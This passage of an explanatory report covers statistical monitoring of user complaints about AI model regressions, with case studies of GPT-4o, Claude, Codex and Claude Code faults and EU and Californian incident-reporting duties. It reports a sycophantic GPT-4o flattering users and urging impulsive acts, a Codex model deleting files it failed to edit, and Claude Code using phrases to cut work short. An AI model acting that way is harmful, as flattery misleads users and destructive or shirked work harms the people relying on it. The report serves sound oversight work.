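The tests by Dai and colleagues assume that each report is independent of earlier ones, but users copy each other. If a popular post leads people to send the same complaint about version B, each copy can multiply the analyst's money by up to 1.7. Five copies in a row can then raise an alarm if she is testing one group, and 22 can if she is testing 10,000. The analyst can run a second set of bets that counts only one report from each set of similar reports. If only the original bets raise an alarm, she should look for a campaign or a popular post before she suspects a defect in the version.

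Late reports make a new version look better than it is. Suppose users eventually send 50 reports about a typical version's first week, but only 40% arrive by the end of that week. If a new version has 30 reports by then, an analyst who compares this with 50 will think it is doing well. She should compare it with 20, the number a typical version would have at that point. Jeong and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment when they reduced their expected numbers to allow for insurance claims that had not yet arrived.

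Reports can also turn out to belong to another group. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example with four events after vaccination. If each has a one-in-three chance of falling in the period of interest, all four will do so 1.2% of the time, which is rare enough to raise an alarm under their plan. If someone later discovers that one event belongs outside that period, only three remain, and at least three would fall there by chance 11% of the time. The same can happen with AI reports when an analyst learns that an error began before the user moved to the new version. Silva and Maro propose choosing in advance how many events might later change and setting thresholds strict enough to allow for that many.

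The group's share of use can change by the hour during a release. Suppose B handles 1% of conversations in the morning and 50% in the evening, with a daily average of 20%. If B is no worse than A, half the evening's reports will concern B, well above the 30% limit calculated from the daily average. The analyst can avoid this false alarm by using B's share of use when the model gave the reported answer, which makes the evening limit 75%. Dai and colleagues say their tests are easy to adapt to changing shares.

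However, no such adjustment helps near the end of a release. Once B handles more than two thirds of conversations, the limit of 1.5 times its share of use exceeds 100%, so its share of reports can never pass it. The analyst then has to compare report rates, for example with MaxSPRT.

Companies may also retire a version before enough reports arrive. If a version handled 1% of conversations for two weeks, the two versions together would receive only about 160 citation reports, far fewer than the 1,900 or more required in the table above. One solution is to group reports by something that outlasts a version, such as a system prompt or a cluster of servers. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest grouping by batches of a medicine to detect manufacturing faults. Another solution is to choose a few important failures before the release and allocate most of *α* to them.

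### A rule for reviewing reports

A statistical alarm always needs several reports. In the betting test, a single report can never more than double the analyst's money, so with 10,000 groups she needs at least 17 reports to reach €100,000. That is too many to wait for if the failure could kill someone. A sensible review rule therefore also considers severity:

| What has happened | What the team does |
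|---|---|
| One report describes serious harm, or a mistake that could have caused it | A person reads it the same day |
| A group passes the Bonferroni threshold | The team starts an investigation |
| A group is flagged only by the false-discovery rule | The team investigates when it has time, most severe failures first |
| Neither rule flags the group | The tests continue |

Reading severe reports individually need not take much time. Versions A and B received 11,000 reports in a month, and if one in 200 describes a severe failure, the team has about two a day to read. Whoever sorts the reports should treat doubtful cases as severe, since reading an extra report takes a few minutes. If a clinician reports that an AI scribe wrote down ten times the dictated dose, somebody should read that note the same day, even if it is the only such report the team has received.

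## Confirming a defect and finding its cause

An alarm means one group of requests is drawing more reports than expected. The excess could come from the way people report, so engineers rerun the reported requests and count the failures themselves. If the model fails more often under the suspect version or settings, they change one thing at a time until they find the cause.

### Replaying reports

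A single replay, like a single report, is not enough to confirm or rule out a defect. If a request fails 10% of the time under the suspect configuration and 1% under the usual one, engineers need about 100 replays under each to detect the difference with 80% power. If the request fails once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. With that many replays, a program has to check the answers.

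Developers should take the requests that users reported for each version and replay all of them on both versions. Suppose versions A and B are equally good but get different requests wrong. The reports about B will mostly contain requests that B gets wrong, so replaying only those would make B look worse than A, and replaying only the reports about A would do the reverse.

The table shows invented results for one request replayed 300 times under each configuration. The first row uses the settings from the user's report, and each of the other rows changes one setting.

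| What the engineers changed | Failures in 300 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 |
| Previous weights | 33 |
| Previous system prompt | 10 |
| High reasoning effort instead of medium | 30 |
| Previous client build | 37 |
| Another type of chip | 35 |

With the previous system prompt, the failure rate falls from 12% to about 3%, a difference of four standard errors. Chance could easily explain the other differences. The new prompt is therefore the likely cause of the higher failure rate on this request, and the engineers would repeat the test on other reported requests.

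This method can mislead when two changes interact, so it is safest to test in both directions, by reverting changes one at a time in the failing configuration and by adding them one at a time to the working one. If a failure needs both a new prompt and a new client, reverting either one stops it, but adding either one alone doesn't produce it. If either change is enough by itself, adding one produces the failure, but reverting one doesn't stop it because the other is still in place.

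Some of the replays have to run on the production system, because a test server may have different chips, lighter traffic or a newer build of the app. Engineers also compare the date of the first failures with the log of changes. If a company makes ten changes a day and the analyst can date the start only to within a week, any of 70 changes could be the cause. If every failing request ran on one type of chip, and a tenth of the changes affected that type, seven are left. The best confirmation is to undo the suspected change and see the failures stop, then restore the change on a test server and see them return.

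### GPT-4o, April 2025

The flattery in GPT-4o came from a change to the model itself. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

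OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Identifying the faulty version did not require a careful comparison of groups, because OpenAI had switched everyone to it within two days, complaints followed at once, and the earlier version had been more balanced. OpenAI has not published the share of answers that were sycophantic.

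It is less clear which part of the update was responsible. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Engineers could test it by training several versions, each without one of the changes, and comparing them.

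OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, but its deployment tests did not include one for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

A collector who counted only thumbs-down ratings might have missed this defect too. Someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain about it, so a flattering version can receive better ratings than an honest one. Written complaints and public posts were more informative because they described what the model had done.

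### Claude, August and September 2025

The faults in Claude in the summer of 2025 were harder to find because there were three, and each affected only some requests. The first began on 5 August, when routing software started sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The second fault produced the Thai characters.

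On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change accidentally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server, but the share of requests affected could have been much smaller. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who made 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going wrong (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The requests were not actually independent, because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get a long run of poor answers while a colleague with the same model noticed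 nothing.

The share also differed between platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Grouping the reports by platform would have pointed towards Anthropic's own service, and grouping them by cluster would have pointed to the servers.

The third fault came from an attempt to repair an older one. Anthropic's software on Google's TPU chips did some calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with more precise 32-bit numbers. The two sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and the software then dropped that token from the list of candidates. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for the case they had noticed. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround.

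The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The chips used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and models. The failures also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. A request that had failed for a user could therefore succeed when replayed on a server with little traffic or with extra logging.

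Anthropic found the faults one at a time. In its first notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the company said that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. Those dates match the period when Thai characters appeared in the Opus models' output. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in its *Model output quality* (2025) log that it had resolved two more faults and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1.

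User reports then led to another rollback. Engineers had noticed the approximate-token bug in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and undone the change there on 4 September. They later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and undid the change there on 12 September. If they had stopped reading reports after the first rollback, Opus 3 would probably have kept the bug for longer. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

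Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small decline is hard to see. It has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it planned to run tests continuously on the production system. Because its privacy rules limit which conversations engineers can read, it also promised tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening those rules.

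### Codex, October 2025

OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex found no single main cause. Complaints had increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI saw no clear evidence of a problem in its usage or main product statistics. The Codex team spent about a week in late October looking for the cause (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

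The team first improved the `/feedback` command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had served it. It encouraged people to use the command to get enough reports to spot a problem in any one cluster, and was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. It also moved all OpenAI employees to the same set-up as customers and removed over 60 feature flags, which left fewer differences between users to investigate.

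Engineers then trained a statistical model to predict, hour by hour, whether users would keep using Codex. Its inputs were the AI model, client build, operating system, time of day, cluster, hardware and subscription plan. If people on one type of hardware leave more often than similar people on another, engineers should investigate the hardware. This method includes users who never report anything. But the hardware may not be why they leave, since older machines might, for example, handle more traffic at night.

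The team therefore also tested each type of hardware directly. It found slight problems on some older machines, and the retention model gave this finding some support. The team then removed those machines. Tibo gives no figures for the size of the effect.

The team found several other problems:

- **Summaries of long conversations.** When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues. More sessions were using this feature over time, and tests showed that performance fell with each summary.
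- **Deleted files.** When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again. If something interrupted it in between, the file was gone.
- **Repeated waiting.** The model sometimes retried a slow task with longer and longer time limits.
- **Changes of language.** A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose made it switch languages in the middle of an answer. OpenAI estimates that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

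The last symptom closely resembles the Thai characters in Claude's output, but the cause was different. A similar complaint about another company's model can suggest what to test, but engineers still have to run the test.

The team also tested every client build from version 0.40 onwards, two months of prompt changes, and the effect of web search, and found that none had made Codex worse. It compared the tokens that the software had sent to the model over several months and found two extra line breaks, which it concluded were harmless. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which OpenAI's tests suggested could reduce performance, so some of the decline may have come from how people used Codex.

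There was at least one more fault. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces it to a client build released on 1 October 2025. As a security measure, that build deleted certain settings before starting any other program. Programs use some of those settings to find the libraries they need for fast calculation. On some computers, programs that Codex started could no longer find these libraries and silently used much slower ones. The same programs ran normally when the user started them directly.

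Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, after 99 days, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. He quotes release notes in which OpenAI thanks him for a "detailed investigation", so there is good evidence that the fault existed and that he found it. In his test of one calculation, the fix cut the time from 2.71 seconds to 0.239. He also says some work on graphics chips ran 100 to 300 times slower, but gives no timings for this.

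His broader claim that OpenAI's team investigated for weeks and "walked away" without finding the cause needs some qualification. The search Tibo describes took about a week. The team did not find this fault, but it was looking into complaints that had begun around 15 September, two weeks before the faulty build came out. The fault also slowed users' programs without making the model's answers worse. It may have contributed to some later complaints that Codex took too long, but nobody has shown how many.

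OpenAI tested client builds, including the faulty one, but missed the problem. That would be expected if the test computers lacked the unusual library settings that triggered it. A report would have needed to include the user's local settings, or at least which program was slow.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the next wave of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model. Customers who used the same models directly through the API did not receive these changes, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reports that the weights were unaffected.

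On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the app seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium was only slightly less capable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

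The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it had done, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

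The bug probably also caused complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Anthropic caches the processed text of a recent conversation and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. Deleting reasoning changed that text, so the system had to process more of the conversation again, which counted against the user's limit. An analyst would have grouped complaints about forgetfulness separately from those about usage limits, but comparing the two groups' client builds and start dates could have shown that they had a common cause.

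Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the app displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic investigated for over a week before it found and confirmed the cause, and it released a fix on 10 April.

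The third change was a system prompt instruction, added on 16 April, that told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no decline in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

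A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the success rate falls from 70% to 67%, a comparison needs about 3,800 independent tasks per prompt to have 80% power. With 500 tasks per prompt, it would detect the drop only about one time in six. Running the same tasks under both prompts helps because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

Anthropic introduced the instruction on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, so nobody had used that model in Claude Code without it. An analyst who looked only at Opus 4.7 might have blamed the new weights. But Opus 4.6 users received the same instruction with no change in weights, so a rise in their complaints from that date would have pointed to the prompt.

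### An audit of 6,852 session files

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, tried to measure the decline before Anthropic published its findings, and filed a long public report on 2 April. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse 6,852 session logs from her team, which contained 234,760 tool calls.

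| Period in 2026 | Files read per file edited |
|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 |

The model was reading much less before making changes. It also rewrote whole files in 11.1% of changes in late March, up from 4.9% at the start. A colleague's script searched for phrases the model uses to avoid work, such as "good stopping point", and found none before 8 March and 173 in the following 17 days. That comparison is informative only if the script was already running before 8 March, and vibecodehq does not give its start date.

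Laurenzo also estimated that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. Claude Code later hid the reasoning text, so she estimated its length from the length of a signature that the system attached to each piece. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 in the 7,146 cases where she had both, but she couldn't check whether this relationship held after the text was hidden.

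Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The model still reasoned on Anthropic's servers, but an analysis of files on the user's computer would find the reasoning missing. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cherny thought the audit had probably misread at least part of the data. He also pointed to the lower default effort and to a feature from early February that let the model decide how long to reason.

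His objection is a good one for the missing reasoning, but it does not explain why the model read fewer files. That change is hard to interpret, mainly because the team's own work had changed. Laurenzo's team sent about the same number of prompts in February (5,608) and March (5,701), but its requests to the model increased 80-fold, partly because it deliberately ran more agents at once. Its tasks may have changed too, and no other team's records were available for comparison.

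The audit also only partly fits Anthropic's later explanation. The largest fall in reading began in mid-February, before any of the three changes. The third period overlaps with the lower default effort but ends three days before the reasoning bug appeared. Laurenzo said that changing the effort setting had not helped, and some users who had been on high effort for weeks reported the same decline. vibecodehq reports that Cherny acknowledged another problem, too little reasoning on some turns, but Anthropic did not include it among its three causes. The February fall still has no confirmed explanation.

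She also found that estimated reasoning varied more by time of day after the text disappeared, and was shortest around 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time. She took this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic denies degrading its models to handle demand. An outsider could test this more directly by sending the same requests every hour for several weeks and scoring the answers without knowing when each request was sent.

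Other outside evidence was weaker. Some users pointed to lower benchmark scores, but according to Techzine, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests. He saw only limited differences where the tests overlapped.

Still, the users were right that something had changed. When someone asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused a decline, he said he didn't, though the reasoning bug was probably active at the time. Anthropic later said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the problems.

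### Complaints without a published cause

Outsiders know about these cases mostly from the companies that made the mistakes. Only those companies have the logs, so nobody else can check figures such as the 16% or the 0.25%. The accounts contain some embarrassing admissions, which makes them more credible, but a company may still prefer to describe faults it has already repaired.

Companies also tend to write such accounts only after finding a defect, so the four investigations can't show what share of waves of complaints come from real defects. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recalls that users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release. Willison writes that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

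There is less evidence about later cases in 2026. According to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating reports on 15 May that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, and marked the incident as resolved two days later. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes the head of Codex saying his team had fixed two issues that could explain a decline over about 48 hours. OpenAI did not say what the issues were, so outsiders can't tell whether the model, the servers or the app was at fault.

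Some complaints still have no confirmed cause. The OpenAI forum thread *We notice the abnormal regression in behavior from the models* includes a support reply requesting examples and noting that nobody has confirmed a cause or a fix. In *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese user describes spells of worse answers from Opus 4.8 since mid-June 2026. The user thinks there is too little evidence to say that Anthropic swapped the weights, and lists many other settings that could have changed.

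The way support staff collect examples can also hide a fault. In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, they ask users to reproduce the problem in a new Codex chat and send its session identifier. This gives engineers a clean example, but a fault that depends on a long or old conversation may not recur in a new one. Anthropic's reasoning bug, for example, appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. It is better to ask for the original session's identifier as well.

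### Fields that would have separated the affected requests

For each change, the table lists the time to the first repair or rollback and the report field that would have isolated the affected requests. Reports don't usually include idle time or local library settings, and few collectors would think to record them in advance. If a report includes a session identifier, engineers can still look up the idle time while the logs exist, but they may have to ask the user about local settings.

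| Fault | Cause | Delay | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | New weights | 4 days | Version |
| Claude: poor answers from Sonnet 4 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Cluster |
| Claude: Thai characters | Faulty setting on TPU servers | 8 days | Hardware |
| Claude: missing tokens | Approximate calculation on TPU chips | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, about 17 for Opus 3 | Hardware and version |
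| Codex: slightly worse answers | Older machines | Not published | Hardware |
| Codex: changes of language | Bug in restricting tokens | Not published | Sampling settings, if they differed between requests |
| Codex: slow programs | Client deleted library settings | 100 days | Client build and local settings |
| Claude Code: less intelligent answers | Lower default effort | 34 days | Reasoning effort |
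| Claude Code: forgetfulness and fast-draining limits | Repeated deletion of reasoning | 15 days | Client build and idle time |
| Claude Code: worse programming | Limits on answer length | 4 days | System prompt version |

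## Deciding when the evidence is enough, and who must be told

Engineers may need weeks to confirm a defect, and users keep encountering the failure in the meantime. The developer can keep watching the reports, investigate, warn users, halt the rollout of the new version, or move everyone back to the earlier one. Some of these steps do much more harm than others if the alarm is false, so those steps need stronger evidence.

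### When to act before confirmation

Suppose an alarm suggests that version B invents a citation in 1,500 of every million conversations, compared with 500 for version A. Engineers need two weeks to confirm this, and B handles 5 million conversations in that time. If the defect is real, moving B's users back to A immediately would prevent 5,000 conversations with invented citations. Those users would also lose B's improvements for two weeks, which the team considers as bad as 1,000 such conversations.

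If *p* is the probability that the defect is real, waiting causes *p* × 5,000 extra harmful conversations on average. Going back costs the equivalent of 1,000 whether or not the defect is real. The team should therefore go back before confirmation if

*p* × 5,000 > 1,000

which means if *p* is above 20%. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of acting divided by the harm avoided. What happens after the two weeks doesn't affect the comparison, because by then the team will know the answer and can make the same choice either way.

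Smaller steps often have lower thresholds. The costs in this table are invented, and the second row assumes that the developer was about to double B's share of use.

| Step | Harmful conversations avoided if the defect is real | Cost of the step | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users who ask for sources | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Stop giving B to more users | 5,000 | 400 | 8% |
| Move B's users back to A | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

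At a probability of 10%, the team would warn users and halt the release but leave existing users on B. Taking one step can also change the threshold for another. After a warning, moving existing users off B avoids only the remaining 4,000 harmful conversations, so the threshold for that step rises to 25%.

Investigating takes only staff time, so it is usually worthwhile at much lower probabilities. A quick investigation can also justify delaying a bigger step. B would cause about 360 extra harmful conversations a day, but if a replay can settle the question by tomorrow, waiting may be better than switching millions of users today and perhaps switching them back.

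### Estimating the probability and the harm

How likely a defect is after a statistical alarm depends partly on how common defects are. Suppose the alarm goes off for 80% of versions that have a defect and 5% of those that don't. If one version in ten has a defect, 1,000 versions produce 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of alarms are true. If only one in 100 has a defect, they produce 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% are true. The same alarm would justify returning to the previous version in the first case but not in the second. A developer can estimate these rates from its past alarms, though it may have few.

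The harm is uncertain too. If rolling back could prevent anywhere from 2,000 to 10,000 harmful conversations, the break-even probability is 50% at the low end of that range and 10% at the high end. A team that puts the probability of a defect at 70% can act without a better estimate of the harm, but a team that puts it at 30% needs a better estimate first.

Severe failures lower the threshold for acting. Suppose a defect in an AI scribe would cause 50 wrong doses in two weeks, and the team considers each as bad as 1,000 invented citations. Acting would then avoid harm equivalent to 50,000 invented citations. If the drawbacks of acting are unchanged, the break-even probability is 2%.

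The threshold for acting is higher when the harm can be corrected later. If the developer could later reach half of the people who received false citations in time to correct the errors, acting early would prevent only 2,500 lasting harms, and the threshold would rise to 40%. A patient may not recover from a wrong dose, so waiting for proof is much riskier in that case.

It also matters whether the team can undo its decision. Restoring the old version for a few days is easy if both versions are still running. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with its precautionary rollback on Sonnet 4. If the developer has already retired the old version, or people have downloaded the new weights, going back may be slow or impossible.

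### Why going back may restore old failures

The old version also had failures, and the new one may have fixed some of them. Suppose A gives a wrong date in 400 of every million conversations, and this is fixed in B. Sending 5 million conversations back to A brings back 2,000 wrong dates. If these are as harmful as invented citations, the total downside of going back rises from 1,000 to 3,000, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 60%.

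Going back to A can also reopen security holes that B had closed. Companies that build on the model may have rewritten their system prompts to suit B, so their products could work worse on A than they did before. The team can check for some of these problems by replaying failures that users reported for A.

Knowing which requests a defect affects may let the developer take a narrower step that avoids most of this loss. In the earlier example, users wanted sources in only 15% of B's conversations. If the developer can recognise those requests and send only them to A, it avoids the invented citations, and far fewer people lose B's improvements. If the loss falls in proportion, to 150, the break-even probability is 3%.

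### Who should collect the reports and decide

A provider bears much of the loss from withdrawing a version, while users bear most of the harm from keeping it. If the provider counted only a tenth of that harm, withdrawal would seem to prevent the equivalent of 500 harmful conversations while causing a loss equivalent to 1,000, so even certainty about the defect wouldn't justify it. Someone else may therefore need to administer the reports, or at least check what the provider does with them. The table gives the strongest argument for each candidate.

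| | Provider | Organisation that uses the model | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Has the logs, release dates and settings | Knows the work and can check answers against its own records | Can combine reports about several companies' models |
| Independence | Loses customers if it ignores serious faults | Wants a product that works and doesn't profit from selling the model | Has no product to protect |
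| Power to act | Can repair or withdraw a version for everyone | Can warn its staff, stop using the product and press the supplier | Can use publicity or legal pressure, and may have regulatory powers |

The provider's case is strongest when speed matters. Dai and colleagues note that the provider can quickly gather more data to explain what people report and can change the system directly. They also warn that it may define the system too narrowly, perhaps by accident, or choose to ignore the findings.

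Even the provider doesn't see everything. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers don't know how people use their models in other companies' products unless those companies tell them. Automatic monitoring also has limits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

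A hospital that uses an AI scribe can compare a note with what the clinician meant, which the provider can't. It can also warn its staff the same day, without waiting for the provider to agree there is a defect. But it sees only its own cases, and it may be reluctant to publicise mistakes in its own clinics.

An independent body has the least data and can't repair the model, but it can pursue a failure the provider would prefer to ignore. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many failures to comply.

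These roles can be combined. The provider could handle urgent faults, and organisations could warn their own users. The independent body could receive a copy of each report with its technical fields, and monthly exposure figures for each version. It could then see whether a failure had become more common and ask why the provider hadn't acted. The provider could still respond quickly but would have less freedom to ignore inconvenient reports. However, the body would depend on the provider for honest exposure figures.

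### Whether combining complaints leads to action

The US consumer-finance regulator handles complaints one by one, while staff at the vaccine system analyse reports in aggregate. Dai and colleagues use this contrast to argue that administrators should combine reports. Government agencies run both systems, and both involve a regulator with power over the industry, so a lack of power doesn't explain why they found action only in the vaccine case.

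They say that, "to the best of our knowledge", no enforcement or legislation followed from the consumer-finance complaints. This may be too strong, because the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine. Those examinations could lead to enforcement even if nobody publishes the link to the complaints.

The vaccine example is also less clear-cut, because doctors' case studies drew attention to myocarditis before researchers analysed the reports together. Their analysis made an existing warning more precise.

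Dai and colleagues also describe two projects outside government whose figures made it hard to dismiss complaints as a few bad experiences. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare collects data on what rideshare drivers earn. Its statistics helped drivers to organise and, according to Dai and colleagues, had a direct effect on legislation.

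Dai and colleagues contrast OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o with its response to people who seemed to develop spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. They suggest that OpenAI's lack of decisive public action on the delusions may be partly because the accounts appeared as individual stories on Reddit and in magazines. Since they first made this argument, OpenAI has described changes to how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis and mania, in its 2025 post on sensitive conversations. If individual stories contributed to those changes, they are more effective at prompting action than the comparison implies.

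Combining reports clearly helps with finding patterns and persuading people that they are real. The contrast between banks and vaccines is much weaker evidence that combining reports makes administrators act, because the two systems also differ in staff, laws and the kind of harm they deal with.

### Reports scattered across companies

When many companies build on one model, each sees only its own users' reports. Suppose 20 companies use the same version, and each normally receives one report a month of a certain failure. A defect then raises this to three. Without a defect, a company would still receive three or more reports in 8% of months, so none of the 20 has a strong reason to investigate. Together they have 60 reports instead of the usual 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

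To discover this, the companies need to agree on a case definition and pool a few figures. A company's monthly entry might read "weights dated 2026-08-14, wrong dose time, 3 cases, 500,000 conversations", which includes nothing that users wrote.

All the companies need to use the same version identifier, because each may change versions on a different day. If 20 other companies use an older version without the defect, and nobody records which version each company uses, the pool contains 80 reports where 40 would be normal, so the threefold rise looks like a doubling.

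Pooled counts can also help locate the cause. If reports triple at all 20 companies, the fault is probably in the version or in shared servers. If one company has 41 reports and the others have one each, the total is still 60, but that company's own system prompt or app is a more likely cause.

Companies may not want to reveal how many conversations they handle, so an independent body could collect the figures and publish only the totals for each version. Rao and colleagues also point to legal obstacles, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and promises to business customers may prevent sharing. Sharing only counts would avoid most of these problems. The combined count might still include someone twice if she complained to both the company and the model's developer, but a shared request identifier would reveal the duplicate.

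### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union and California require some AI companies to report serious events to the authorities, and a New York law will do so from 2027. The table covers the European and Californian duties.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 otherwise |
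| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

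The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Five thousand invented citations would probably not meet this definition, and neither would most of the problems users report.

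In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* puts the delay at 16 months for the listed purposes, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

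Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the time limits run from the day the provider, or where applicable the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider therefore can't wait for a full investigation. Anthropic took 30 days to correct the misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests, twice the longest limit. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

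Grouped reports could help a provider decide whether its AI system is reasonably likely to have caused a harm. If a patient is harmed after a note written with an AI scribe gives the wrong dose, the note alone may not show whether the scribe or the clinician made the mistake. Thirty reports of the same mistake from one version of the scribe would make the scribe a much more likely cause.

Article 73 may also complicate a decision to roll back to the old version. During an investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The same paragraph requires corrective action, so it doesn't clearly forbid an urgent rollback. The safest course is to save the faulty version's weights, settings and logs, tell the authority what will change, and then roll back.

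Article 72 comes closest to requiring this kind of analysis. Providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Grouping reports by version would be a good way to do this, but the article doesn't mention versions or prescribe any method. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first postponed rules begin to apply. The template would be an obvious place to ask for counts by version.

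Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a similar provision for models with systemic risk. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it also requires companies to collect and analyse data but does not specify how.

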